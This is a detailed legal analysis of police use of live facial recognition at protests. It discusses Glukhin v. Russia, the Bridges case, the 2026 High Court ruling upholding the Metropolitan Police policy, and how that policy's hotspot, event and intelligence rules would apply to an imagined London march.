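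After listing these gaps, the judges expressed only "strong doubts" about the quality of the law. They had already said that they could not separate lawfulness from necessity in this case and would examine the two together. They then assumed that the police had been trying to prevent crime and asked whether the measures were necessary.

The Court regarded both uses of facial recognition as "particularly intrusive". It held that such measures need a high level of justification, and live recognition the highest. The data also deserved special protection because it showed that Glukhin had taken part in a protest, which revealed his political opinion. His offence, by contrast, was minor and involved no violence, damage or danger to transport. The Court added that using facial recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on expression and assembly. It concluded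 that neither the search of the Telegram pictures nor the live search met a "pressing social need".

### What the court did not decide

The court strongly doubted that Russian law met the quality of law requirement, but it did not find that the law failed it. Palmiotto and Menéndez González, Cocito (2024) in *Glukhin v. Russia*, and Zalnieriute (2023) in *Glukhin v. Russia. App. No. 11519/20. Judgment* all overstate the decision by reporting such a finding. The gaps in the law contributed to the judges' conclusion on necessity, which they reached "in the light of all the above considerations". But a protester cannot cite *Glukhin* as a case that a state lost on legality. Russia would probably have lost even with detailed rules, because the offence was so minor.

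The court made no finding under Article 11. It mentioned assembly when discussing the chilling effect, but did not decide whether facial recognition restricts the freedom of people who join or stay away from a demonstration. Its findings under Article 8 concern only the man the police were looking for. No other passenger had complained, so the court did not have to decide whether the police could scan everyone else in the underground to find him. Most people filmed at a march are, like those passengers, not the person the police are looking for.

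The court also did not ban facial recognition. It said the question was not whether the technology "may in general be regarded as justified", and accepted that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern identification techniques. The court quoted a recommendation by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights that states should never use facial recognition to identify peaceful participants in an assembly, but did not adopt it as a rule.

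Yet the judges also concluded that using the technology against someone exercising freedom of expression, as Glukhin was, is incompatible with the "ideals and values" of a democratic society. Palmiotto and Menéndez González think the judgment shifts between different positions. The two statements are compatible if the second covers only peaceful protesters whom police suspect of, at most, a minor offence. That reading leaves open whether police may scan a peaceful march to find one violent person.

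The court also left open whether prosecutors may use evidence that police obtain through unlawful facial recognition. Glukhin's complaint about his trial concerned the absence of a prosecutor, and the judges found no need to rule on it separately.

### Criticism and defence of the judgment

The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 called the ruling "groundbreaking" in *European Court of Human Rights*, a statement published on the day of the judgment. It had intervened in the case and has long wanted a moratorium on biometric technologies. Academic commentators were less satisfied, mostly because the court had not asked whether live facial recognition can ever be compatible with the Convention. Cocito suggests that this omission may even count against the argument that human rights law requires a ban.

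Zalnieriute accuses the court of "procedural fetishism", meaning that it concentrates on safeguards and avoids asking whether the state should have the power at all. Zalnieriute argues that by criticising Russia for lacking authorisation procedures, the court implies that mass surveillance would be acceptable with the right ones. Zalnieriute also doubts that the court would be as strict with a country it considers less authoritarian, and points to *Big Brother Watch*, where the court accepted bulk interception in principle.

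Zalnieriute's criticism applies better to the discussion of legality than to the result. The judges found a violation because the police had used a highly intrusive tool against a peaceful man over a missing notification, and no authorisation procedure would have changed that. They also left open whether the technology is generally acceptable, so they did not approve it. Zalnieriute is more convincing about later cases, because if Glukhin's harmless behaviour was decisive, a government can argue that a more serious offence justifies the same search.

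Palmiotto and Menéndez González object more specifically to the court's list, arguing that a law cannot meaningfully define the categories of people whom live facial recognition may target, because the system scans everyone who passes. It does scan everyone, but a law can still specify whose faces the police may put on a watchlist, and where and when they may look for them. Such rules would prevent the police from listing someone like Glukhin for a missing notification, although other demonstrators would still have their faces scanned.

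The same authors call *Glukhin* a "clear-cut case" because the law was vague and the offence was administrative. They regret that the court gave no guidance on which crimes are serious enough to justify facial recognition, for example whether police may use it to find a burglar or only someone who threatens life or physical safety. Gabrielli (2025), in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technologies in the Context of Peaceful Protest*, imagines a harder case in which the law is clear and the suspect is violent. The police would still have to process the faces of everyone around the suspect, including peaceful protesters.

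Gabrielli also questions whether live recognition always needs stricter treatment than a retrospective search. Police can run a retrospective search on any stored recording, however old, and identify thousands of people within hours. *Glukhin* supports this concern, since the police used the retrospective search to identify Glukhin and the live one only to locate him. The judges called both uses particularly intrusive but hardly explained why the live search was worse.

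There is a good case for the court's restraint. It decides individual complaints, and Gabrielli acknowledges that designing a legal framework may be a task for legislators. Police use facial recognition in many ways. The judges had little information about how the Moscow system worked, and no government was defending a well-regulated system. A general ruling would have affected every member state on the basis of one badly documented Russian case.

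That argument does not explain why the judges left the quality of Russian law undecided. Glukhin had complained about it, and they had already identified the gaps. A finding on legality would have established that these gaps are enough for a government to lose a case. But the necessity ruling protects peaceful protesters in a way that the kettling judgment in *Auray* did not, because even a state with detailed rules for facial recognition may not use it as Russia did.

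### Other complaints about Moscow's cameras

An earlier complaint, by the activist Alyona Popova and the opposition politician Vladimir Milov, concerns the scanning of a whole crowd. According to Human Rights Watch's *Moscow's Use of Facial Recognition Technology Challenged* (2020), they were among at least 20,000 people at an authorised rally in Moscow on 29 September 2019. Meduza's *Claim filed against Russia at European Court of Human Rights* (2020) reports that people had to enter through metal detectors with CCTV cameras attached.

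Popova and Milov first sued the city department that runs the cameras and asked for a ban on facial recognition at mass events and protests. A Moscow court ruled in March 2020 that the system did not violate citizens' privacy (The Moscow Times, *Russian Court Rules in Favor of Facial Recognition Over Privacy Claims*, 2020). Popova and Milov applied to the Strasbourg court that summer. Their lawyer, Kirill Koroteyev, said it would be that court's first case on facial recognition as a tool of mass surveillance.

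Their complaint is more relevant than Glukhin's to the live use of facial recognition at a British demonstration, because it focuses on the people the cameras scan rather than on an arrest. The Strasbourg court can still hear such cases against Russia if the events took place before 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. As of December 2026, the court does not appear to have published a decision on this complaint or a second judgment on police use of live facial recognition.

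Russian police have sometimes been more open about the technology since Glukhin's arrest. OVD-Info quotes a Moscow police document stating that a system called "Sphera" had identified someone as a participant in a rally. Such a document would have given Glukhin the proof he lacked. But that person could not complain to Strasbourg, because the police took them to the station on 23 September 2022, a week after the court's jurisdiction over new events in Russia ended.

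## How the English courts applied the test to police policies

English judges have ruled twice on whether a police force's rules for live facial recognition are good enough to count as law. South Wales Police lost in 2020 because its documents did not settle whom officers could look for or where they could put the cameras. The Metropolitan Police won in April 2026 with a policy that has rules on both, although the claimants argued that those rules still let officers set up cameras in most of London.

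### Bridges in the High Court

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, complained about two deployments, one in a busy shopping area in December 2017 and one at a protest in March 2018. At the protest he stood about 25 to 30 metres from the camera van and, by his account, saw no officers giving out information about the technology. He initially relied on Articles 8, 10 and 11 but did not pursue the claims under Articles 10 and 11. The courts therefore treated the scanning of a protester only as a privacy issue.

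In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), Bridges argued that the police had no power to use the technology because no statute gave them one. The High Court rejected this argument. The police have a common law duty to prevent and detect crime, and the Supreme Court had held in *Catt* (2015) that they may obtain and store information for such purposes, though not by "intrusive methods" such as entering private property. The High Court took "intrusive" to mean physically intrusive, so officers need a statute to take fingerprints or a DNA swab but not to use a camera, which does not touch anyone. Nobody disputed this reasoning on appeal or in the 2026 case, so no higher court has tested it.

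*Catt* is an awkward precedent. The police had recorded a peace campaigner's presence at demonstrations in an "extremism database", although he had no convictions. The Supreme Court found the rules on the database sufficient. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights held that keeping the data was disproportionate, without deciding whether the rules were sufficient. A book chapter, *Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* (2024), criticises the Strasbourg court for avoiding that question after noticing "significant ambiguity" in the criteria for collecting the data. Some of the Strasbourg judges also thought the quality of the law was the central issue.

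The High Court then found that South Wales Police had sufficient rules for using its power. Besides the common law, it relied on the Data Protection Act 2018, the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice and the force's own policies. The court said it was "neither necessary nor practical" for legislation to specify which offences could put someone on a watchlist or how sensitive the software should be. The judges noted that the force was still testing the technology and might improve its policies, and they expected the legal framework to need periodic review.

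### What South Wales Police had left open

Bridges won his appeal on legality in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020). The Court of Appeal found the High Court's remarks about future review "a little curious", because an interference either is in accordance with the law or is not. The force could not rely on weaker rules while it was trialling the technology.

The judges accepted that more intrusive measures need more precise rules. They considered live facial recognition more intrusive than the written notes and photograph in *Catt*, but less intrusive than keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted, as in *S and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). They saw it as more serious than ordinary photography because it was new and automated, used sensitive data, and processed the faces of large numbers of people of no interest to the police.

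One of the force's documents allowed officers to put four groups on a watchlist: people suspected of an offence, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges considered the first three categories objective, but the last could cover anyone who interested the police. A later document left that category out, and the force's operating procedure did not define who could be on a watchlist. The force's barrister could not show the Court of Appeal anything that specified where officers could use the cameras. The force had used them at all types of event because it was testing them.

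The judges approved of the automatic deletion of a passer-by's data if there was no match, calling it "crucial". Nobody at the force saw that data, so nobody could misuse it. But the judges wanted the rules to require deletion, because a policy that only describes how a system currently works does not stop the force from changing the system.

The judges did not tell the force what its new policy should contain. They said the force could still refuse to confirm or deny whether a particular person was on a watchlist, and that it was not for the court to say whether the rules should be national or local. They suggested that a clear answer about who was on the watchlist might also settle where the cameras could go, since police would often, perhaps always, choose places where they had reason to expect those people. Under the London policy, police do not always choose locations on that basis.

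Bridges lost on proportionality because the effect on him was negligible. The Court of Appeal added that this effect did not carry more weight because the cameras affected many other people in the same way. That reasoning is easier to accept for privacy in a shopping street than for a demonstration, where the harm partly depends on how many people stay away.

### Why a police policy can count as law

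The Court of Appeal accepted that a force's own policy can be part of the "law" if the force publishes it. It relied on *Munjaz v. the United Kingdom* (2012), a Strasbourg case about the seclusion of patients at Ashworth, a high-security hospital. The policy in that case applied only to Ashworth, but it described the hospital's discretion clearly enough to protect the patient against arbitrary treatment.

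Lord Sumption had said in *Catt* that rules need not be in a statute if they operate within a framework of law and can be effectively enforced. In South Wales the Data Protection Act supplied much of that framework. It requires the police to have a law enforcement purpose and, for sensitive data, to show that the processing is strictly necessary. The Information Commissioner and the courts can enforce it. The Court of Appeal considered the Act important but not sufficient by itself, because it does not specify whom officers should put on a watchlist.

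The weakness of this approach is that a force can rewrite its own rules. In *Malone*, the United Kingdom lost partly because it was unclear which telephone-tapping procedures the government was free to change. A published policy is better because people can read it and ask a court to enforce it. But the Metropolitan Police could widen its policy at any time without asking Parliament, and a claimant would then have to start again. *Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* makes a related criticism of the College of Policing's guidance, which is not legally binding, and calls for legislation because courts consider only the issues the parties raise.

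### The claim against the Metropolitan Police

The second case began when Shaun Thompson was mistakenly identified near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. The police were looking for his brother, who was accused of seriously injuring Thompson and had allegedly then breached his bail. According to Big Brother Watch, officers held Thompson for more than 20 minutes and checked him for scars and tattoos.

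The court never ruled on that stop. Thompson and Silkie Carlo brought their claim in May 2024, while an earlier policy was in force. The Metropolitan Police had decided in March to review that policy, and after the claim began the force accepted that some parts were not clearly expressed. The force published a new policy on 11 September 2024. Big Brother Watch credits the legal action with several improvements, including the removal of a category for "associates" of people on a watchlist. The claimants withdrew their original grounds, the force paid Thompson a settlement, and the case continued as a challenge to the new policy.

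Thompson and Carlo's challenge was narrow. They argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras, but not that it was disproportionate. They accepted that the police had the power to use live facial recognition, that the policy was accessible and that some uses were lawful. They did not name any missing safeguard, whereas Bridges had proposed five, including a requirement that police have reason to suspect that wanted people are at the location.

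Holgate and Farbey assessed this argument using Lord Sumption's formula from *Gallagher*, under which a power must not leave officials so free that its scope is "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply ...". The judges emphasised the quoted words. In their view, breadth alone does not make a power unlawful, as long as principles in law or policy prevent arbitrary decisions. They took the meaning of "arbitrary" from Lord Bingham, who had mentioned whim, caprice, malice, predilection and the use of a power for an improper purpose.

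Lord Bingham's definition comes from the House of Lords judgment in *Gillan*, which upheld the stop and search power that the Strasbourg court later found unlawful. Holgate and Farbey reconciled the two judgments by reading the Strasbourg one as a ruling on an unfettered power, which let a constable search people on a hunch. They contrasted that power with the one in *Roberts* (2015), where the Supreme Court upheld a power to search for weapons. There, an officer could authorise searches only with a reasonable belief, supported by evidence, and only in a defined area for a limited time.

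The claimants made their task harder by conceding proportionality. They objected to the amount of discretion but had given up the test that Lord Sumption considered the only way to measure it.

### The rules on crime hotspots

The parties argued mainly about crime hotspots, one of the reasons the policy allows for a deployment. The policy defines a hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate or the rate at which crime is rising is in the top quarter for the local police command area. Officers may rely on crime data, intelligence or "operational experience as to future criminality". They may put the cameras in the hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres of it.

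The officer applying for the deployment must identify the main types of offence in the hotspot, such as theft, violence or drug offences. These partly determine who can be on the watchlist:

- people sought by the local command on reasonable suspicion of an offence of one of those types
- people suspected of a serious crime anywhere in London
- people wanted by the courts
- people subject to certain court orders connected with one of those types of offence
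- offenders under restrictions that protect the public from sexual, violent or other dangerous offenders.

Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police director responsible for facial recognition, explained in a witness statement how the force finds hotspots. The force divides the map of London into hexagons with 200-metre sides. It scores each one by the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened, and adjusts the score for crime in neighbouring hexagons. The grid is fixed, so officers cannot move a boundary to include a place they want to monitor.

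This is a much stronger constraint than anything South Wales Police had, but the definition quoted in the judgment does not mention hexagons or the scoring method. It also allows officers to rely on operational experience alone. The claimants called that term opaque and subjective. The judges replied that it meant the force's collective specialist knowledge, which still had to show that the area was in the top quarter. They did not explain how experience could establish such a ranking if the crime figures did not. A published rule that experience may supplement the figures but not replace them would have solved this problem.

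### How much of London the rules cover

Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, calculated for the claimants how much of London the hotspot rules covered. In his second report, he found that 47% of the police district was in a hotspot and another 38% was close enough to count as an access route, or 85% in total. The police objected that he had included the Thames, private gardens and other places where officers could not put a camera, and had treated everything within 300 metres of a hotspot as an access route. When Utley looked only at roads, paths and roadsides, and used the police's view of what counted as an access route, his total fell to 62%.

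| Estimate | What it measures | In a hotspot | On access routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utley's second report | All land | 47% | 38% | 85% |
| Utley's third report | Roads, paths and roadsides | 52% | 10% | 62% |
| Metropolitan Police | All land | 25% | not given | not given |
| Metropolitan Police | Hotspot land where a camera could stand, as a share of London | 7.6% | not given | not given |

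The policy's top-quarter rule can cover almost half of London because it uses two rankings, and an area needs to be in the top quarter of only one. Suppose a police command area contains 100 small areas of equal size. The 25 with the highest crime rates qualify as hotspots, and so do the 25 where crime is rising fastest. Hotspots cover 25% of the command area if the two lists are identical, and 50% if they have no places in common. If the rankings are unrelated, about six places are on both lists and hotspots cover about 44%.

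Utley's 47% implies that only about three places in 100 are on both lists. This is plausible, because a few extra burglaries can cause a steep percentage rise in a quiet area but make little difference in a busy one. His figure for roads can exceed 50% because hotspots may contain more road than other areas. A single ranking would produce the police figure of 25%. Utley may therefore have been measuring what the policy allows, and the police the hotspots they actually identify.

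The police's 7.6% also understates how much of London's public space is in hotspots, because it counts public places in hotspots as a share of all land in London, including rivers and buildings. By the police's own figures, cameras could stand on about 30% of the land in hotspots. If the same is true in the rest of London, hotspots contain about a quarter of all the places where police could put a camera. That figure is more useful for someone walking through the city, because it leaves out the rivers and buildings.

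The rule also compares each area only with others in the same command area, so a part of outer London where crime is low by London standards will always have hotspots. If crime fell by half everywhere, the number of hotspots would stay the same.

### Whether the area matters

Holgate and Farbey called the figures of 85% and 62% "unenlightening" and refused to admit Utley's reports. They saw no inherent link between the area a policy covers and its legality, so even a policy covering most of London might be lawful. They are right in principle. If a rule allowed a constable to scan people in a single square whenever he felt like it, the small area would not make his decisions less arbitrary.

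The judges also objected that Utley had considered only the rules on location and ignored the limits on purpose and watchlists. They noted that the claimants had not challenged the choice of the top quarter, although that choice produced his results. The claimants also wanted to show that police could choose almost any crowded place, but their solicitors had not asked Utley to study crowds. Chiswick gave examples of busy places that did not meet the hotspot criteria, such as Tower Bridge, Tate Modern and Knightsbridge. She also showed that the number of passers-by varied widely between the hotspots police used, from about 97 faces a minute at a shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush to about nine in Thornton Heath.

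So the rule does constrain the police, since they cannot use crime hotspots as a reason to scan visitors at Tate Modern. But it does not determine which of the many eligible places they choose, and the more places a rule permits, the more that choice depends on something other than the rule. The size of the permitted area is therefore some evidence of how much discretion remains, though it cannot settle whether the policy is lawful. In *Gillan*, the Strasbourg court took into account that the police had repeatedly authorised searches across all of Greater London.

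The same objection applies to the judges' wider distinction between a policy and its application. The claimants pointed out that some watchlists used in different places had exactly the same number of names, though each contained between about 10,000 and 17,000. The judges agreed this was hard to explain as coincidence and that the police might have reused lists. But they said the claimants had not properly pleaded the point, and that it concerned how police applied the policy, not the policy's quality as law. Yet Lord Sumption said in *Gallagher* that terms can be so vague or general that officials are as free in practice as if their power were unlimited. Evidence of what officials do can help a court decide whether that has happened, as the search statistics did in *Gillan*, although the claimants' evidence here was too limited to prove it.

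### Interlocking rules and a chain of command

Holgate and Farbey answered the claimants by looking at the policy as a whole. Its rules on purpose, people and places apply together, so an officer who has found a hotspot must still have a permitted purpose and a properly compiled watchlist. A group chaired by a Deputy Assistant Commissioner considers requests for the cameras, which must include assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection. Three levels of commanders supervise the deployment, and officers must keep a log of it. The judges thought this "clear chain of command" was far removed from the whim of an individual officer.

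The claimants' main objection was that the people on a watchlist might have no connection with the place where it was used. Nothing stopped the police from looking in north-east London for someone who lived and committed crimes in the south-west. The force conceded that people in three of the five categories need not have any link with the location: those suspected of serious crimes, those wanted by the courts, and offenders under public protection restrictions. The Court of Appeal, by contrast, had suggested that police would choose places where they expected to find the people on their list.

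The judges answered that a deployment must be designed to find at least some people, and that once it was, adding other names would not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by. That is mostly true of the scan itself, which is the same for everyone, but a longer watchlist gives the software more opportunities to mistake a passer-by for someone else. Tests described in the same judgment produced roughly ten times as many false alerts with 10,000 names as with 1,000.

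A chain of command protects well against a constable who acts on prejudice or curiosity. It gives less protection if the force itself prefers to use the cameras in certain neighbourhoods or against certain groups, because everyone in the chain works for that force. In *Bridges*, the Information Commissioner asked for independent authorisation of deployments and watchlists. The Court of Appeal did not require it, partly because South Wales Police used the cameras openly. The London policy does not provide for it either.

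### Whether a proportionality check can limit a broad power

Under the London policy, the authorising officer must refuse any disproportionate deployment. The officer must be satisfied that the deployment is likely to achieve its aim, that no less intrusive method would do, and that it strikes a fair balance between policing and people's rights. The policy gives examples of sensitive places, such as clinics, schools and places of worship, and tells officers to consider the chilling effect on protests. The claimants said that this guidance merely restated the law and asked officers to obey it. Holgate and Farbey disagreed, because the guidance dealt with practical situations and gave officers a clear sequence for considering them.

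The claimants had a point, because the Human Rights Act already requires the police to act proportionately. If a policy could pass the test of legality by reminding officers of that duty, hardly any police power would fail it. In South Wales, the law already required deployments to be necessary for a law enforcement purpose, and that was not enough. Courts are also supposed to decide legality before proportionality. If a court relies on an officer's sense of proportion to limit an otherwise open-ended power, the result depends on the judgment the rules are meant to control.

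But under the London policy, officers consider proportionality only after they have applied the rules on purpose, people and places, and they must justify their answer in writing, so a court can review their reasons. The power in *Gillan* had no comparable limit on whom a constable could stop. A proportionality check can reasonably narrow a power that other rules already limit, but it would be a poor substitute for those rules. The judgment should not encourage a force to adopt a policy that requires little more than proportionality.

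### Criticism and the planned appeal

The Equality and Human Rights Commission asked the judges to treat the technology as more intrusive because it had developed since 2020 and was being used around political protest. Holgate and Farbey saw no evidence of a significant change. They added that the cameras were not aimed at the claimants, in whom the police had no interest. They also declined to consider permanent camera systems, such as the one in Croydon, because discussing their future consequences would be speculation.

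That question soon became more pressing because the force decided to extend its fixed cameras to central London. During the Croydon pilot, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). William Page of Birmingham Law School, writing for Inforrm, a media law blog, argues that the police must amend the policy to cover fixed cameras because it mainly addresses mobile deployments.

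Page's main criticism is that the claimants argued a narrow case. The judges did not decide whether the police need live facial recognition for all the offences on their list, or whether any particular deployment was proportionate. They accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could lack the quality of law, but found that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination. Page calls this a missed opportunity. He also doubts that telling officers to consider the effect on protected groups is enough to stop them from choosing locations in a discriminatory way.

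Thompson intends to appeal with the support of Big Brother Watch, which was still raising money for the case when it published *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* on 30 April 2026. As of December 2026, the Court of Appeal does not appear to have published a decision.

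## Facial recognition at a protest under London's rules

The High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy in April 2026 without applying it to a particular demonstration. A protester relying on Article 11 would first have to show that scanning a crowd restricts peaceful assembly. The policy would then have to set out clearly enough when police may scan a march and whom they may look for.

### Whether scanning a crowd restricts assembly

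The Court of Appeal in *Bridges* considered the effect on an unmatched passer-by negligible, however many others the cameras affected. Holgate and Farbey summarise this as a matter of judgment, "not multiplication". On that view, the negligible effects of scanning 20,000 marchers do not add up to a serious one.

But that ruling was only about privacy. The chilling effect harms different people: those who stay at home, whom the cameras never scan, and those who march without them. A demonstration's impact also depends on its size. If 5% of 20,000 people stay away, the organisers lose 1,000 marchers, even if the cameras barely affect those who come.

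A 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights on new technologies and assemblies treated this harm as serious and criticised the routine recording of protesters combined with facial recognition. People may not demonstrate if they fear that the authorities could identify them and retaliate. The Equality and Human Rights Commission told the High Court that live facial recognition at protests risks a chilling effect on rights "central to democratic functioning". The Strasbourg court expressed a similar concern in *Glukhin*, but about identifying and arresting peaceful protesters, not about scanning everyone else.

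The Metropolitan Police acknowledges in its policy that using facial recognition cameras at a protest "may deter individuals from exercising their fundamental rights". Officers must assume that Article 8 applies whenever someone walks past a camera, but Articles 10 and 11 are relevant only "in some cases". The force has not conceded that every deployment at a protest is a restriction in law, but it would find it hard to dismiss the deterrent effect as fanciful.

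Cameras might also encourage some people to attend. The policy tells officers to consider whether a deployment would reassure people that they can exercise their rights safely. In Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026), Deputy Assistant Commissioner James Harman said that Jewish and Muslim communities had felt intimidated by earlier protests and that some people had avoided central London. Such reassurance could help to justify a restriction, but the restriction would still exist for anyone the cameras deterred.

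Whether facial recognition restricts freedom of assembly under Article 11 probably depends largely on why the cameras are there. The argument that it does is strong if police announce a deployment because of a march and put the cameras where marchers will arrive, since Article 11 also covers measures taken before an assembly. The argument is weaker if a van is parked in a shopping street for unrelated reasons and a march happens to pass. It is strongest for someone whom officers stop after an alert and prevent from reaching the march.

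### Evidence that people stay away

Silkie Carlo gave the most direct evidence of deterrence in the London case. She missed the demonstration at the Coronation and avoids the Notting Hill Carnival because of the cameras. She was describing her actual behaviour rather than predicting it, but she is one person who leads a campaign against the technology, so her decisions are weak evidence of how others react. She also worried that Big Brother Watch's supporters would be less willing to demonstrate, but the judges refused to admit the statement in which she said so because it did not help them decide whether the policy had the quality of law.

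Opinion polls cover more people but often don't measure whether facial recognition deters them from protesting. Jaffer (2026) reports in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* that most Londoners polled had concerns about facial recognition, including errors, racial bias and privacy, but someone can have all these concerns and still go on a march.

Even a poll that asked people whether they would avoid a protest with cameras would only measure their intentions. Some who said they would stay away would go anyway if they cared enough about the cause, and others might be too wary of surveillance to answer. The poll would also not separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of a large police presence, or identify people who would still attend but cover their faces.

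Police records also do not show whether facial recognition keeps people away from protests. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's log of deployments up to mid-October, shows that cameras at King's Cross scanned about 3,000 faces an hour on the Saturday of a large protest in May, compared with about 5,300 an hour on a Wednesday in April. The lower rate is not evidence that protesters stayed away, because the log includes commuters and tourists too, and the cameras may have been in a different place.

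Comparing turnout at two marches would not isolate the effect of live facial recognition. Biometric Update's *London police face questions after not deploying LFR at far-right rally* reports that more than 110,000 people joined the anti-immigration Unite the Kingdom march in September 2025, when police did not use the technology. Police used it for the next such march in May 2026, but they also deployed about 4,000 officers across central London and imposed conditions on the route and the speakers, so any change in attendance could have had several causes. A convincing study would need to compare similar marches with and without live facial recognition, and to reach people who stayed at home.

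The evidence therefore shows that live facial recognition can deter someone from protesting, but not how many people it deters. Evidence of a deterrent effect may be enough to establish a restriction. In *Nurettin Aldemir*, the Strasbourg court took into account that prosecution might discourage protesters, without requiring an estimate of how many. The number matters more when a court decides whether a restriction is proportionate.

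### An imagined march along Oxford Street

Suppose 20,000 people plan to march on a Saturday from Marble Arch along Oxford Street to Trafalgar Square. The September 2024 rules would apply. The Metropolitan Police expected to publish updated documents by March 2026, but as of November its website still listed the existing ones as in force and under review.

The policy allows three uses of live facial recognition, each with its own rules:

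| Use | What police need | Where the cameras may go |
|---|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | A small area in the top quarter locally for crime or for rising crime | In the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres |
| Public event | Intelligence that a threat to public safety is likely | At the event, within about 300 metres of it, or near the closest transport access points |
| Specific intelligence | Intelligence that a particular person who may be on a watchlist is likely to be there | At that location |

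#### The route crosses a crime hotspot

Police could use the hotspot rule even if they had no concern about the march itself. According to the log, they treated Marble Arch, Bond Street station and Oxford Circus as crime hotspots several times in 2026. The policy gives a demonstration passing through a hotspot as an example of when officers should consider Articles 10 and 11, but it does not prohibit a deployment there.

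The hotspot watchlist depends partly on the main types of offence in the area. The policy's list of possible types includes theft, violence, drugs, terrorism, bail offences, fraud, damage to property and immigration offences, but not public order offences as a separate type. Police therefore could not normally list someone under the local category merely because they were suspected of breaching the conditions on an earlier march.

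Leaving out public order offences narrows the watchlist, but people with protest-related cases could still be on it. Someone suspected of spraying paint on a building could be listed if property damage was one of the main problems in the hotspot. Police can also list people wanted by the courts, whatever the original offence was, and that could include someone who missed a hearing about a protest offence.

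A Saturday march has been unlikely to encounter a hotspot deployment. Every hotspot deployment in the 2026 log took place on a weekday, apart from one Saturday in Croydon and an entry for Barking whose date looks like a typing error. But no rule quoted in the judgment limits them to weekdays, and police planned to start using permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's surveillance newsletter *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

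Permanent cameras would make it harder for marchers to know when police are scanning them. Police plan to switch the cameras on only for deployments, so marchers would see them on every march and have to rely on signs and officers to find out whether facial recognition was on.

#### Police expect a threat to public safety

The second use covers any event that police expect the public to attend, which includes almost every march. The main limit is that police must have intelligence that a threat to public safety is likely. That threat can come from people other than the marchers. If police learned that a violent group planned to attack a march, the rule could allow cameras that mainly scanned the marchers.

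For an event, the watchlist may include:

- people with a conviction or caution under the Terrorism Act 2000 or certain other terrorism, explosives and national security laws
- people whom police reasonably suspect of a recordable offence "of a type giving rise to a threat to public safety"
- people whom police reasonably suspect of a serious crime
- people wanted by the courts
- people whom a court order bars from the area
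- people under certain court orders connected with violence, weapons, terrorism or sexual offences
- offenders under restrictions that protect the public.

The policy also lets police list people they want to question under counter-terrorism and border security powers, but only where those powers apply, which would exclude most marches.

The terrorism category does not require current suspicion or any link with the event. The Terrorism Act 2000 covers very serious conduct, but also makes it an offence to display something in public in a way that suggests support for a banned organisation. Someone convicted over a placard could therefore be on the watchlist for an unrelated march years later. Anyone with such a conviction can work out that the rule applies to them, so it is easy to foresee. The main objection would be that it is disproportionate.

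The category for threats to public safety is less clear. A recordable offence is, roughly, one serious enough for police to keep on national records, and many public order offences qualify. Police could put someone suspected of fighting at a previous demonstration on a watchlist, although public order offences are not on the hotspot list. But if someone is suspected of blocking a road, an officer might think this threatens public safety because it delays ambulances, while the suspect's lawyer might call it an inconvenience.

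Holgate and Farbey thought nobody could challenge the foreseeability of the event watchlist. They were right about most of its categories, which depend on a conviction, a warrant or a court order, but the category for suspects depends on how officers classify an offence. It is still much narrower than the South Wales category, which covered anyone about whom police wanted intelligence, because officers must have reasonable grounds for suspicion. A published list of the offences that count, like the one for hotspots, would remove most of the uncertainty.

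The location rule is also open to interpretation. For the imagined march, the closest transport access point seems to be Marble Arch Underground station. Police might argue that a railway terminus farther away also qualifies because many marchers will arrive there. The more broadly police interpret "nearest", the less the rule helps a marcher predict where the cameras will be.

#### Police are looking for one person

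The third use would apply if, for example, police had specific intelligence that a man wanted for a stabbing would join the march. Police may look for suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, offenders under public protection restrictions, missing people, vulnerable people who need help and, where necessary, victims of serious crime. A person suspected of an ordinary public order offence would not qualify without a warrant.

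Under this rule, police may use the cameras only to find the person the intelligence is about. This is the narrowest of the three purposes, but they might still scan 20,000 people to find one. The rule is fairly foreseeable because its conditions are specific. Whether such a search is justified would depend on how dangerous the person is and whether officers could find them another way.

### Weighing the chilling effect

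Before approving any of these deployments, the authorising officer must consider how it would affect people's rights. Under paragraph 6.4 of the policy, this is the "starting point", and officers are to consider the risk that some people will be less willing to join a lawful assembly. Paragraph 6.5 repeats this, using protests as an example.

A protester can ask a court to enforce this policy. If the officer approving cameras on Oxford Street never considered the march, the court could find that the force had not followed its policy. Otherwise, the officer's written reasons would show what benefit police expected and why they rejected less intrusive methods. Police would struggle to defend a general statement that the cameras might deter some people from protesting but would help to catch criminals.

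The guidance is weaker on how much weight officers should give the chilling effect. It does not set the higher standard for protests that the Equality and Human Rights Commission wanted, or reserve deployments at protests for a particular level of crime. Two officers could read the same paragraphs, agree that some people would stay away, and reach opposite decisions. That is normal for a proportionality assessment, but marchers cannot predict the result from these paragraphs alone.

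Some of the guidance on privacy is also poorly suited to marches. Joining a march can reveal a political opinion, but the policy's examples of sensitive places don't include protests. The policy assumes that people typically expect less privacy on a busy central London street than on a quiet suburban one. Large marches often take place on busy central streets, so an officer who focused on privacy could underestimate the effect on protesters.

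The policy is more favourable to protesters than *Bridges* in how it treats the number of people affected. Under the policy, officers should consider a deployment less likely to be proportionate if it affects more people's rights, a point Holgate and Farbey considered particularly important. The force is free to set itself a stricter standard than *Bridges*, and doing so makes more sense for a demonstration.

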